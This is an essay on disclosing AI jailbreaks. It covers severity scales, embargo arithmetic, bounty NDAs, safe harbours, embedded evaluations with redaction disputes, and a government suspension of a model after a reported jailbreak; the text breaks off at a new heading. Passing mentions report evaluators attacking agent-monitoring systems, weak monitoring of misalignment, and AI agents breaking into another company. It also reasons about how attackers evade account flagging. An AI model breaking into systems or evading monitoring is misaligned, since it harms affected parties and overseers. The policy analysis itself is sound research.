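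A 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, makes a fairer comparison of full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the target population, but it didn't change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were busy.

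Even if publishing a weakness doesn't change the total number of attacks, their timing matters a great deal for a closed AI model. An attack that would probably fail after the developer has repaired the safeguard may succeed if publication brings it forward by a month.

Neither study covers AI misuse, where the evidence is much thinner. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes tests by 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws. 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although Fable 5 was suspended before its test was finished.

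Someone with 0DIN's catalogue would have learned little from one more jailbreak for Opus 4.7, but more from one for Fable 5. Most attackers presumably have a smaller collection. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of testing.

There is even less evidence about what attackers do after a jailbreak becomes public. Kovacs, a SecurityWeek journalist, reports that Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 after a researcher shared examples of a supposed jailbreak, and found no evidence that anybody had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. But Anthropic was checking its own product. It also said that the examples contained only general public information, so this case is poor evidence of what would happen if someone published a strong jailbreak.

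### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets, tasks or types of attack |
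| Ease of weaponization | Attackers need less effort and less skill with AI to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The assessors add up the scores to get a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop there and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. They can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it.

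Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of the published examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets level 4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials gets level 0.

In another example, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that can find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. No other tool could find it at that date, so the jailbreak would score high. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that yields the same answer gets level 0. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the more general point that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace later.

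Publishing a jailbreak technique raises its severity score, even though the model hasn't changed. A public technique gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing only the model's name and failure rate wouldn't raise the score, unless the technique is just to make the harmful request directly.

If publishing a jailbreak raises its rating and a developer repairs the highest-rated jailbreaks first, an evaluator who reports privately may wait longer for a repair than one who publishes. This gives evaluators an incentive to publish. Developers could avoid this by rating each privately reported jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if it had been published, and using the higher rating to schedule the repair.

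*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four different axes. "Universality" and "unlocks" roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. "Depth" covers whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out alone. "Diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, with publishing a technique and publishing a prompt as separate steps. This separation suits evaluators better than Anthropic's version, because a reader who knows only the technique still has to build a working prompt.

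Forty percent of 0DIN's score, explained in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, depends on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects. The rest depends on how flexible the jailbreak is and how dangerous its results are. Publicity isn't a factor, so a score like this is useful for comparing techniques but can't help an evaluator decide when to publish.

None of these scales predicts whether anyone will use a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that organisations made the mistake of spending years using CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, to decide what to patch first, although it doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The US government has since stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS.

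### What a biological scale would need

A scale for biological misuse would need a different way to measure capability gain. Cyber assessors can run existing scanners and see what they find, but biologists would have to run uplift studies, which take far longer.

They would also have to decide whether the people working without the model may use open-weight models with weak safeguards. If so, one such model could put every equally capable closed model at level 0. That rating might accurately describe what the next attacker gains, but it would give every developer the same excuse for doing nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection about researchers applies here too. A biological scale could report the gain both with and without the permissive models in the comparison.

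Assessors would have to split the third axis into two scores, one for the skill needed to get an answer from the model and one for the skill needed to act on it. In cyber misuse, the model can sometimes write and run most of an attack itself, but biological misuse also takes materials and laboratory skill.

Finally, level 0 must not mean that the answers are safe to publish. Log4Shell became less dangerous partly because defenders learned to detect and patch it, but instructions for a pathogen don't become harmless when more people have them. A jailbreak may add nothing for an attacker who already gets the same answers from another model, but publishing those answers would still give them to people who use neither model.

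### Counting attacker-days for Model A

A rough calculation for the closed Model A illustrates the trade-off. Suppose one attacker a day already uses the weakness in secret. Publishing everything immediately would add 20 attackers a day but embarrass the developer into a repair within 3 days, for a total of 21 × 3 = 63 attacker-days. If the evaluator instead agrees to a 30-day embargo and the developer finishes the repair on the last day, the total is 1 × 30 = 30 attacker-days. An embargo would have to last 63 days to be as bad as immediate publication.

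Let s be the number of secret attackers per day, let a be the number publication adds per day, and let r be the number of days from publication to repair. Publishing at once results in (s + a) × r attacker-days, and an embargo of E days results in s × E. The two are equal when E = (s + a) × r / s. All the inputs below are invented.

| Change to the example | Publish at once | 30-day embargo | Equal at |
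| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63 | 30 | 63 days |
| Five secret attackers a day | 75 | 150 | 15 days |
| Publication only doubles the number of attackers | 6 | 30 | 6 days |
| The repair takes 21 days even after publication | 441 | 30 | 441 days |
| Publishing only the name and rate adds 2 a day and brings a repair in 5 days | 15 | 30 | 15 days |

Whether immediate publication is the better choice depends on assumptions that an evaluator can rarely check. A doubling, the smallest increase that Dark Reading reports from the 2012 study, would make it the better choice. A hundredfold increase would give 300 attacker-days and make it much the worse one. With the 21-day repair, the longest that Anthropic's work on Fable 5 could have taken, publication looks like a very bad choice.

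The last row is the most useful for evaluators because it separates the pressure on the developer from the help to attackers. If publishing only the name and rate gets the developer to fix the weakness in 5 days, it is better than the embargo as long as it attracts fewer than 5 extra attackers a day. Evidence that disclosure speeds up software patches suggests publicity creates pressure, but nobody knows how much of that pressure comes from the name alone.

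The example also assumes that the developer uses the embargo to repair the model. If it does nothing for 30 days and acts only after publication, the total is 30 + 63 = 93, which is worse than publishing at once. The embargo is still better on average unless the chance of this delay is above about 52%. An evaluator could reasonably put the chance higher than that for a developer that never answers email.

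Counting attacker-days gives every attacker equal weight, which is probably wrong, because people who find a weakness themselves are likely to be more skilled than people who copy it from a report. If each of the 20 newcomers is a tenth as dangerous as the secret attacker, immediate publication results in the equivalent of 9 attacker-days and is better than the embargo.

For biology, though, counting people may make more sense than counting days, because someone who has received accurate instructions can keep them after the repair. If the secret attacker is the same person every day, only one person gets the instructions during the 30-day embargo, compared with at least 21 after publication. The embargo then looks far better, even though the model stays weak for ten times as long.

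### Why the sum changes for Model B

The calculation for Model A depends on a repair that ends the attacks, but no such repair is possible for copies of Model B that people have already downloaded.

With the same numbers, immediate publication gives 21 × 365 = 7,665 attacker-days over a year. A 30-day embargo followed by full publication gives 30 days with one attacker and 335 days with 21, or 7,065 attacker-days, which is only about 8% fewer. Withholding the prompts permanently leaves 365 attacker-days, if nobody else publishes them and the name alone attracts no other attackers.

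For Model B, then, what the evaluator publishes matters far more than when. The companies that host the model can reduce total misuse by adding filters, and attackers will lose interest as better models appear. Neither changes this comparison, because an embargo only delays new attackers.

The assumption that the name attracts nobody is doubtful, however, because both models answered plainly worded questions.

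### Whether naming a weak model steers attackers to it

Naming a weak model saves an attacker from having to search for one. If a quarter of available models answer dangerous questions, someone who tries models at random will need about four attempts to find one that does. If only one model in 52 does, the search takes about 26 attempts on average. Either way, testing each model with a plainly worded question takes minutes, so the attacker saves little time.

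Naming a weak model may help an attacker more by making it easier to avoid detection. Suppose each failed attempt on a closed model has a 5% chance of leading the developer to flag the account. The chance of at least one flag would be about 14% after three failures and about 72% after 25. Naming the only weak model would let attackers skip those attempts, but the name would help much less if many models were weak.

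Naming the weak model helps an attacker even less when permissive open-weight models are freely available. An attacker who privately runs one of those in BioTIER's ranking avoids account monitoring, and has a reason to switch to the named model only if it gives better answers.

Naming a model is most dangerous when the model is clearly more capable than anything people can download and most of its rivals refuse the same requests. In that case it makes sense to wait a few weeks for a repair before naming it. SecureBio estimates that closed models have a four-month lead, so the model's advantage over downloadable ones may not last long.

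Developers could use data they already have to test whether naming a model when publishing a weakness attracts more attacks. They could count flagged requests to the named model before and after publication, and compare the change with that for a similar model the evaluator didn't name. If flagged requests rose from 40 to 60 a day on the named model and from 40 to 50 on the other, about 10 of the extra 20 would probably be due to the name. The developer would have to exclude requests from journalists and curious users who were only checking the claim. Hosting companies could do the same for open-weight models, but nobody could count the requests to private copies.

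If the evaluator reports the same rate for Model A and Model B, a careful attacker with suitable hardware has good reason to choose Model B, which no developer can monitor or repair. Also naming Model A then gives attackers little extra help, unless its answers are noticeably better. The evaluator should have a specialist compare a sample of the answers before deciding whether to name both models on the same day.

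## Who decides what is published

An evaluator's right to publish depends largely on how it came to test the model. It may decide that publishing Model A's name and failure rate would do more good than harm, but have already signed away the right to publish either. An ordinary user has promised the developer very little, while people who join a bounty programme or work inside the company have promised much more.

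### Testing without an invitation

Uninvited researchers haven't agreed to keep their results secret, but their testing may break the developer's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. The developer can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may worry about a lawsuit. Without the account, the researcher can't rerun the test just before publication to check that the weakness is still there.

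Software companies reduce this risk with a safe harbour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to treat good-faith research as authorised if it follows their disclosure policy, and to promise not to sue. It also cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others for a legal safe harbour in AI, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would stop the developer from suspending researchers' accounts.

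Anthropic wrote its safe harbour for software flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company promises not to take legal action against people who try in good faith to find and report flaws in its websites and systems. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In May 2026 Anthropic also listed jailbreaks as out of scope in the rules for its software bounty. Each page gives a different email address for reporting jailbreaks, but neither explicitly extends the safe harbour to people who use it.

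Even for software flaws, the promise gives researchers limited protection. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it promises only not to sue, so it could still suspend the researcher's account. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal that a flaw exists until Anthropic has given them written notice. The 2025 policy sets no deadline for that notice. Researchers who published without it, following the deadlines Anthropic sets for other people's software, might lose their legal protection.

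Extending these rules unchanged to jailbreaks wouldn't work well either. Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. One successful attack is enough to prove a software flaw, but measuring a failure rate takes many dangerous questions. If the evaluator in the example had stopped at 20 questions and Model A had answered 6, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 52%, compared with 24% to 36% for 60 out of 200. A safe harbour for AI testing would have to allow enough questions for a useful estimate, perhaps on condition that the researcher stores the answers securely and deletes them afterwards.

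Longpre and Appel summarise a reporting system proposed by 34 authors, who want system providers to be required to offer safe harbours. The group also urges governments to give priority to buying AI systems that outsiders have evaluated, according to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. That would give developers a commercial reason to allow outside evaluation. But a compulsory safe harbour would do little for disclosure if developers could deny it to researchers who publish without their permission. Researchers' duty to wait before publishing also needs an end date, or a slow developer could use the safe harbour to delay publication indefinitely.

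A reasonable worry is that someone who wants dangerous answers could collect them and claim to be doing research if the developer noticed. Requiring researchers to register before they start, or to report a weakness within a few days of finding it, would make that excuse harder to use. But registration would also deter some honest researchers, particularly those who want to stay anonymous.

### What bounty participants sign

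A bounty programme gives outsiders permission to attack a model and pays them for what they find. In return, they usually accept strict limits on what they can say. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the terms posted in May 2026, they can say that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without permission, they can't disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, "information about the models being tested" or any jailbreak, including those that Anthropic has fixed.

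Anthropic can use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation to Participant". It could therefore describe a participant's jailbreak in a paper while the participant still needed permission to mention it.

OpenAI's biological programme is about as strict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its rule that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Because the rule includes "communications", it would appear to stop a participant from publishing the date of a report or how long OpenAI took to answer it, although neither fact would help anybody attack the model.

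Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works very differently.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDA | Required | Required | None |
| Publishing after a repair | Only with consent | Only with consent | Allowed once the timing is coordinated |
| Telling another affected developer | Unclear | Appears to need consent | Allowed |
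| Payment | Bounty | Up to $35,000 | None |

The terms of Anthropic's biological program appear to bar evaluators from warning a second developer without consent, since they prohibit disclosing jailbreaks anywhere "outside of the Program" and a rival company is outside it. They therefore look less ambiguous on this point than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. However, Anthropic promises never to place restrictions on reporting software flaws to other organisations.

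Under these bounty programmes, a researcher who finds a biological jailbreak can be paid for it or keep the right to talk about it, but not both. Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks by email from people outside the programmes, but offers them no clear legal protection. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak, which is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case.

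An evaluator that wants to publish a model's name and failure rate should therefore read the NDA before applying to a programme. The evaluator of Model A could publish the failure rate of 60 out of 200 if it had tested the model as an ordinary user, but it would need the developer's consent if it had run the same questions as a participant in a programme like Anthropic's.

### Safety or reputation

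Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary before a weakness is fixed, but they object that the NDAs go much further and protect the reputations of individual companies more than they protect the public.

Developers have other reasons to want a say in what is published. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with deep access can learn where a classifier fails and how to get around it, and that attackers could exploit this knowledge if it leaked. A tester who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's technical secrets to another. Developers also face legal risk, because a court may be able to force disclosure of an incident report once they have shared it with an outsider.

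The same paper also lists reputational damage among the risks of giving outsiders access. The public has no reason to share a company's concern about its reputation. Part of the case for disclosure is that bad publicity makes companies fix problems.

One way to judge an NDA is to ask who would be harmed if each item it covers were published. Publishing Anthropic's question set or the details of its classifiers would help attackers, and publishing the questions would also spoil the test. But if a participant announced in December that they had found a universal jailbreak in June and that Anthropic had fixed it in July, the announcement would probably harm only Anthropic, and the quick fix might even improve the company's reputation. This suggests that the critics are right to object to restrictions on disclosing fixed jailbreaks, but wrong to object to keeping the questions and classifier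 details confidential.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cyber programme is more open because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. But accurate answers about a pathogen stay dangerous even after the model's weakness is fixed, which justifies keeping prompts and answers secret for longer in biology than in cyber.

Strict terms can also deprive developers of useful reports. When OpenAI launched a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News were mostly critical, and one who was interested in the work said that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell jailbreaks on the black market, so it has a reason to make its programme attractive.

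### Who grades the jailbreak

The company that receives a jailbreak usually also decides how serious it is. In its biological programme, Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. Anthropic decides what counts as substantial harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's participants can't see its rubric either. Forum users complained that people whose submissions OpenAI rejects have no recourse.

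Developers decide how severe a reported jailbreak is, though neither they nor the people who report it are well placed to judge. A lower rating saves the developer money and helps it claim that its model withstood outside testing. A higher rating brings the person who reported the jailbreak more money and a better story.

The terms of both biological programmes make it hard for a reporter to take a dispute over a grade elsewhere. A researcher would normally show the evidence to another expert, but the NDA prevents that. The developer therefore controls both the grade and whether anyone else can check it.

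Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A reporter could then appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

Those statistics could overstate how often developers wrongly reject reports, because people mostly appeal when they think they have been treated unfairly. Suppose a developer rejects 100 reports, 10 of them wrongly. If those 10 reporters appeal along with 10 others, the expert will overturn half of the appeals, although only a tenth of the rejections were wrong. Having the expert also regrade a random sample of rejected reports would give a fairer figure and catch some mistakes that reporters didn't challenge.

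Outsiders can score cyber jailbreaks themselves on the public severity scale that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, then compare their scores with the developer's. Biology has no equivalent scale, although SecureBio's BioTIER categories could be a starting point.

### From silence to a full report

Contracted evaluators see far more than bounty participants, and some now work inside the developer's offices. In an embedded assessment, evaluators have much the same access to the company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. In the first, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

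Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for this kind of work. These levels would work equally well for contracted tests of biological or cyber safeguards.

| What the public gets | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The developer risks least, so it may agree more readily | Nobody outside can press for a repair |
| A statement that a review took place, with its purpose and dates | Reviews can't happen entirely in secret | Readers may assume the developer passed |
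| A summary of findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers learn the verdict | They can't judge the evidence |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Readers can check the reasoning | It takes longer and reveals more |

At each level, the developer still gets the full findings in private. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions, and would then publish a response saying which recommendations it will follow. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects its conclusions. AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, already forbids developers to redact results just because they are unfavourable.

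A reluctant developer might ask for an exit clause, which lets it block publication of the findings as long as the evaluator can still disclose the review's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues say this might persuade more developers to take part but would let them withhold bad results.

How much a developer can hide by using an exit clause to block a report depends on how readers interpret the missing report. Suppose one review in five finds a serious problem, and the developer blocks all of those reports plus a tenth of the others for ordinary commercial reasons. About 71% of the missing reports would then describe a serious problem. Readers who understood this would treat a missing report as a bad sign, which would give the developer a reason to let mildly critical reports through. This works only if the public knows a report was due, so an exit clause should never let the developer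 conceal that a review took place.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French report on the announcement, stresses that the company can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

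Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. These evaluators include SecureBio, the one most likely to find a weak biological safeguard.

In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

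Both companies have given up the power to decide whether a report is published but have kept a say over what is in it. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is reasonable if it needs a few weeks to repair a weakness. But if the assessor feels unable to refuse and there is no limit, a series of short delays could keep a report unpublished until the model is obsolete. An agreement could allow one delay of a fixed length and require the assessor to publish the dates when the developer asked for it and when it ended.

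The agreed scope of an evaluation can limit what is published as much as redaction can. An assessor hired to study how a company monitors its own agents might notice that the public chatbot's biology filter is weak. If the agreement covers only the monitoring, the assessor may not know whether it can publish the finding about the filter, or even investigate it. OpenAI describes earlier outside testing as open-ended, with the outside teams using their own methods. An open-ended agreement suits unexpected findings better than a fixed list of topics.

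The right to redact can also be broader than it sounds. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. For METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

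### When the withheld evidence changes the verdict

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give some idea of how much difference redaction makes. They cover the behaviour of the company's models and the speed of its research, not safeguards against misuse, but redaction creates the same problem for readers.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause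 one, not because the safeguards were good.

A reader of the public version could easily have reached the same conclusion as the reviewers but wrongly credited good monitoring. The difference matters because the reviewers' reason would no longer hold for better models, whereas good monitoring might still work.

METR had agreed to this review before the October terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say this at the top of the review, and add that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. So readers know that the missing examples made Anthropic look worse and that the company let METR say so, but they still can't see the examples.

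In the other case, METR could compare the public and private versions of a single claim. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

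The public wording left out the uncertainty. Although it contained no false statements, the omission was enough to change how a reader would understand the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

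For the study published the same day, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. This is far better than a general statement that some material is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no other redacted information was important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some supporting context from that report without marking each omission.

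An evaluator of safeguards could give a reason for each redaction. The evaluator might state that it removed three passages because they would help an attacker and a fourth because the developer considered it commercially sensitive, and that only the report's second conclusion depends on any of them. Readers could then see which conclusion to doubt and whose interests the redactions served.

### Who could settle a dispute over a redaction

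An evaluator that disagrees with a redaction can now say that the developer removed something important, but has no obvious place to appeal. Outsiders have even less power. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's redacted study. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information.

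White said the material was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because Anthropic thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, but a company with no interest in safety would give the same reason for protecting its trade secrets. White accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and calls this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

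Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a senior safety employee and then to an oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the safety committee of OpenAI's board. The same bodies could also hear disputes over redactions. They already have access to confidential material, so nothing new would have to leave the company. But an evaluator might reasonably doubt that a developer's own oversight body would often rule against the developer.

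An outside arbiter would be more credible. For a finding about biological safeguards, a biosecurity specialist could probably decide in an afternoon whether a passage would help an attacker. Commercial redactions are harder to arbitrate, because most people who can judge whether a passage would help a rival have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

The two sides should choose the arbiter before testing starts, when neither knows whether the result will embarrass the developer. During a dispute, the evaluator could publish the report without the contested passage and mark the gap as disputed. This protects the secret if the developer turns out to be right, without delaying the rest of the report. The arbiter could also order a compromise, such as publishing a range instead of an exact figure.

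### The evaluator's own interests

Evaluators have their own reasons to publish too much or too little. A security company can use an alarming result to sell a product, as Cisco and 0DIN could with theirs. An independent researcher may want attention, and a nonprofit may hope that a striking finding will bring in donations. A contracted evaluator has to consider whether the developer will invite it back.

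METR has tried to avoid depending on AI companies for money. METR says it has never accepted funding from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to soften a report out of financial need.

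Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that money isn't the main problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the independence rules for financial auditors applied. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The October terms removed the veto a month after the article appeared, but as far as is known Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

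METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and wrote that the report did not "adequately support its conclusion" that the risk from automated research was very low. METR published both the original and an updated version of its review, with an appendix on the differences. Five months later, Anthropic gave it more access. But this record includes only published reviews, and outsiders would not know if an evaluator had decided not to pursue an awkward question.

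Charnock and colleagues recommend rules from other industries, such as regular changes of staff and a waiting period before evaluators can take a job with a company they have assessed. They don't want to exclude everyone with past connections to these companies, because few people have the necessary skills. At a minimum, they say, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid payments that depend on the result. By that standard, a bounty that pays more for a worse jailbreak creates a conflict of interest, which is another reason for someone other than the evaluator to grade the jailbreak's severity.

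Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues instead that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She accepts that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright.

Six weeks after Cotra wrote this, METR published the study from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement to a degree she had warned against. An evaluator's independence therefore matters most when the developer has heavily redacted the report. Such a report should say who paid for the work, what the developer supplied for free, whether the developer can end the evaluator's access, and which authors have worked for the developer.

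## When governments are told

An evaluator who gets no response from a developer can take a finding to a government, which can warn power companies in private, bring rival developers together, or order a company to restrict a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, because Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak.

### From a phone call to a ban

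Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic relied on stronger safeguards to keep those abilities from Fable 5's users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company says that Anthropic told the government about the planned release several times and that the government didn't object (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

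Amazon's researchers tested the new model and found a way past its safeguards. In *The week that changed AI*, the fullest account of what followed, Herrera and Nolan (2026) write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning, but doesn't name them.

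Anthropic probably heard before the government did, though the evidence is thin. Herrera and Nolan give no date for Amazon's message and don't say who told them about it. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’*, three days before their article, that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Even if Anthropic heard first, its head start was probably two days at most, because Amazon was testing a model released on the Tuesday.

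The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details. Herrera and Nolan report that officials would also have accepted a repair, but nobody can retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes.

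At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get approval before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

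Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. After Anthropic had trained a filter against the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users had been without the model for more than two and a half weeks.

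### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The flaws in Amazon's demonstration were minor and already public, and less capable models could find them too. One of those models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had got only the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to drop the controls.

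Officials thought the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. They told Axios that they didn't see other companies' models as a threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's finding convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's most dangerous abilities were imminent.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was judging what the technique had produced so far, while officials were worried about what somebody might get out of the model next. Tests on weaker models provide good evidence about the first but little about the second. An evaluator who reports a jailbreak of a very capable model should therefore show both what the technique has unlocked and which more dangerous requests it failed to unlock.

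A stronger version of the government's case is hard to believe. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If they had, Amazon's report would presumably have included at least one result that weaker models couldn't reproduce.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details to act on. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have thought it was correcting an exaggerated claim while officials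 heard a company refusing to take them seriously.

Moussouris predicted that any attempt to fix the weakness would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's account of the new filter suggests that the fix worked better than she predicted, but that it did make the model worse for defenders.

### What each party stood to gain

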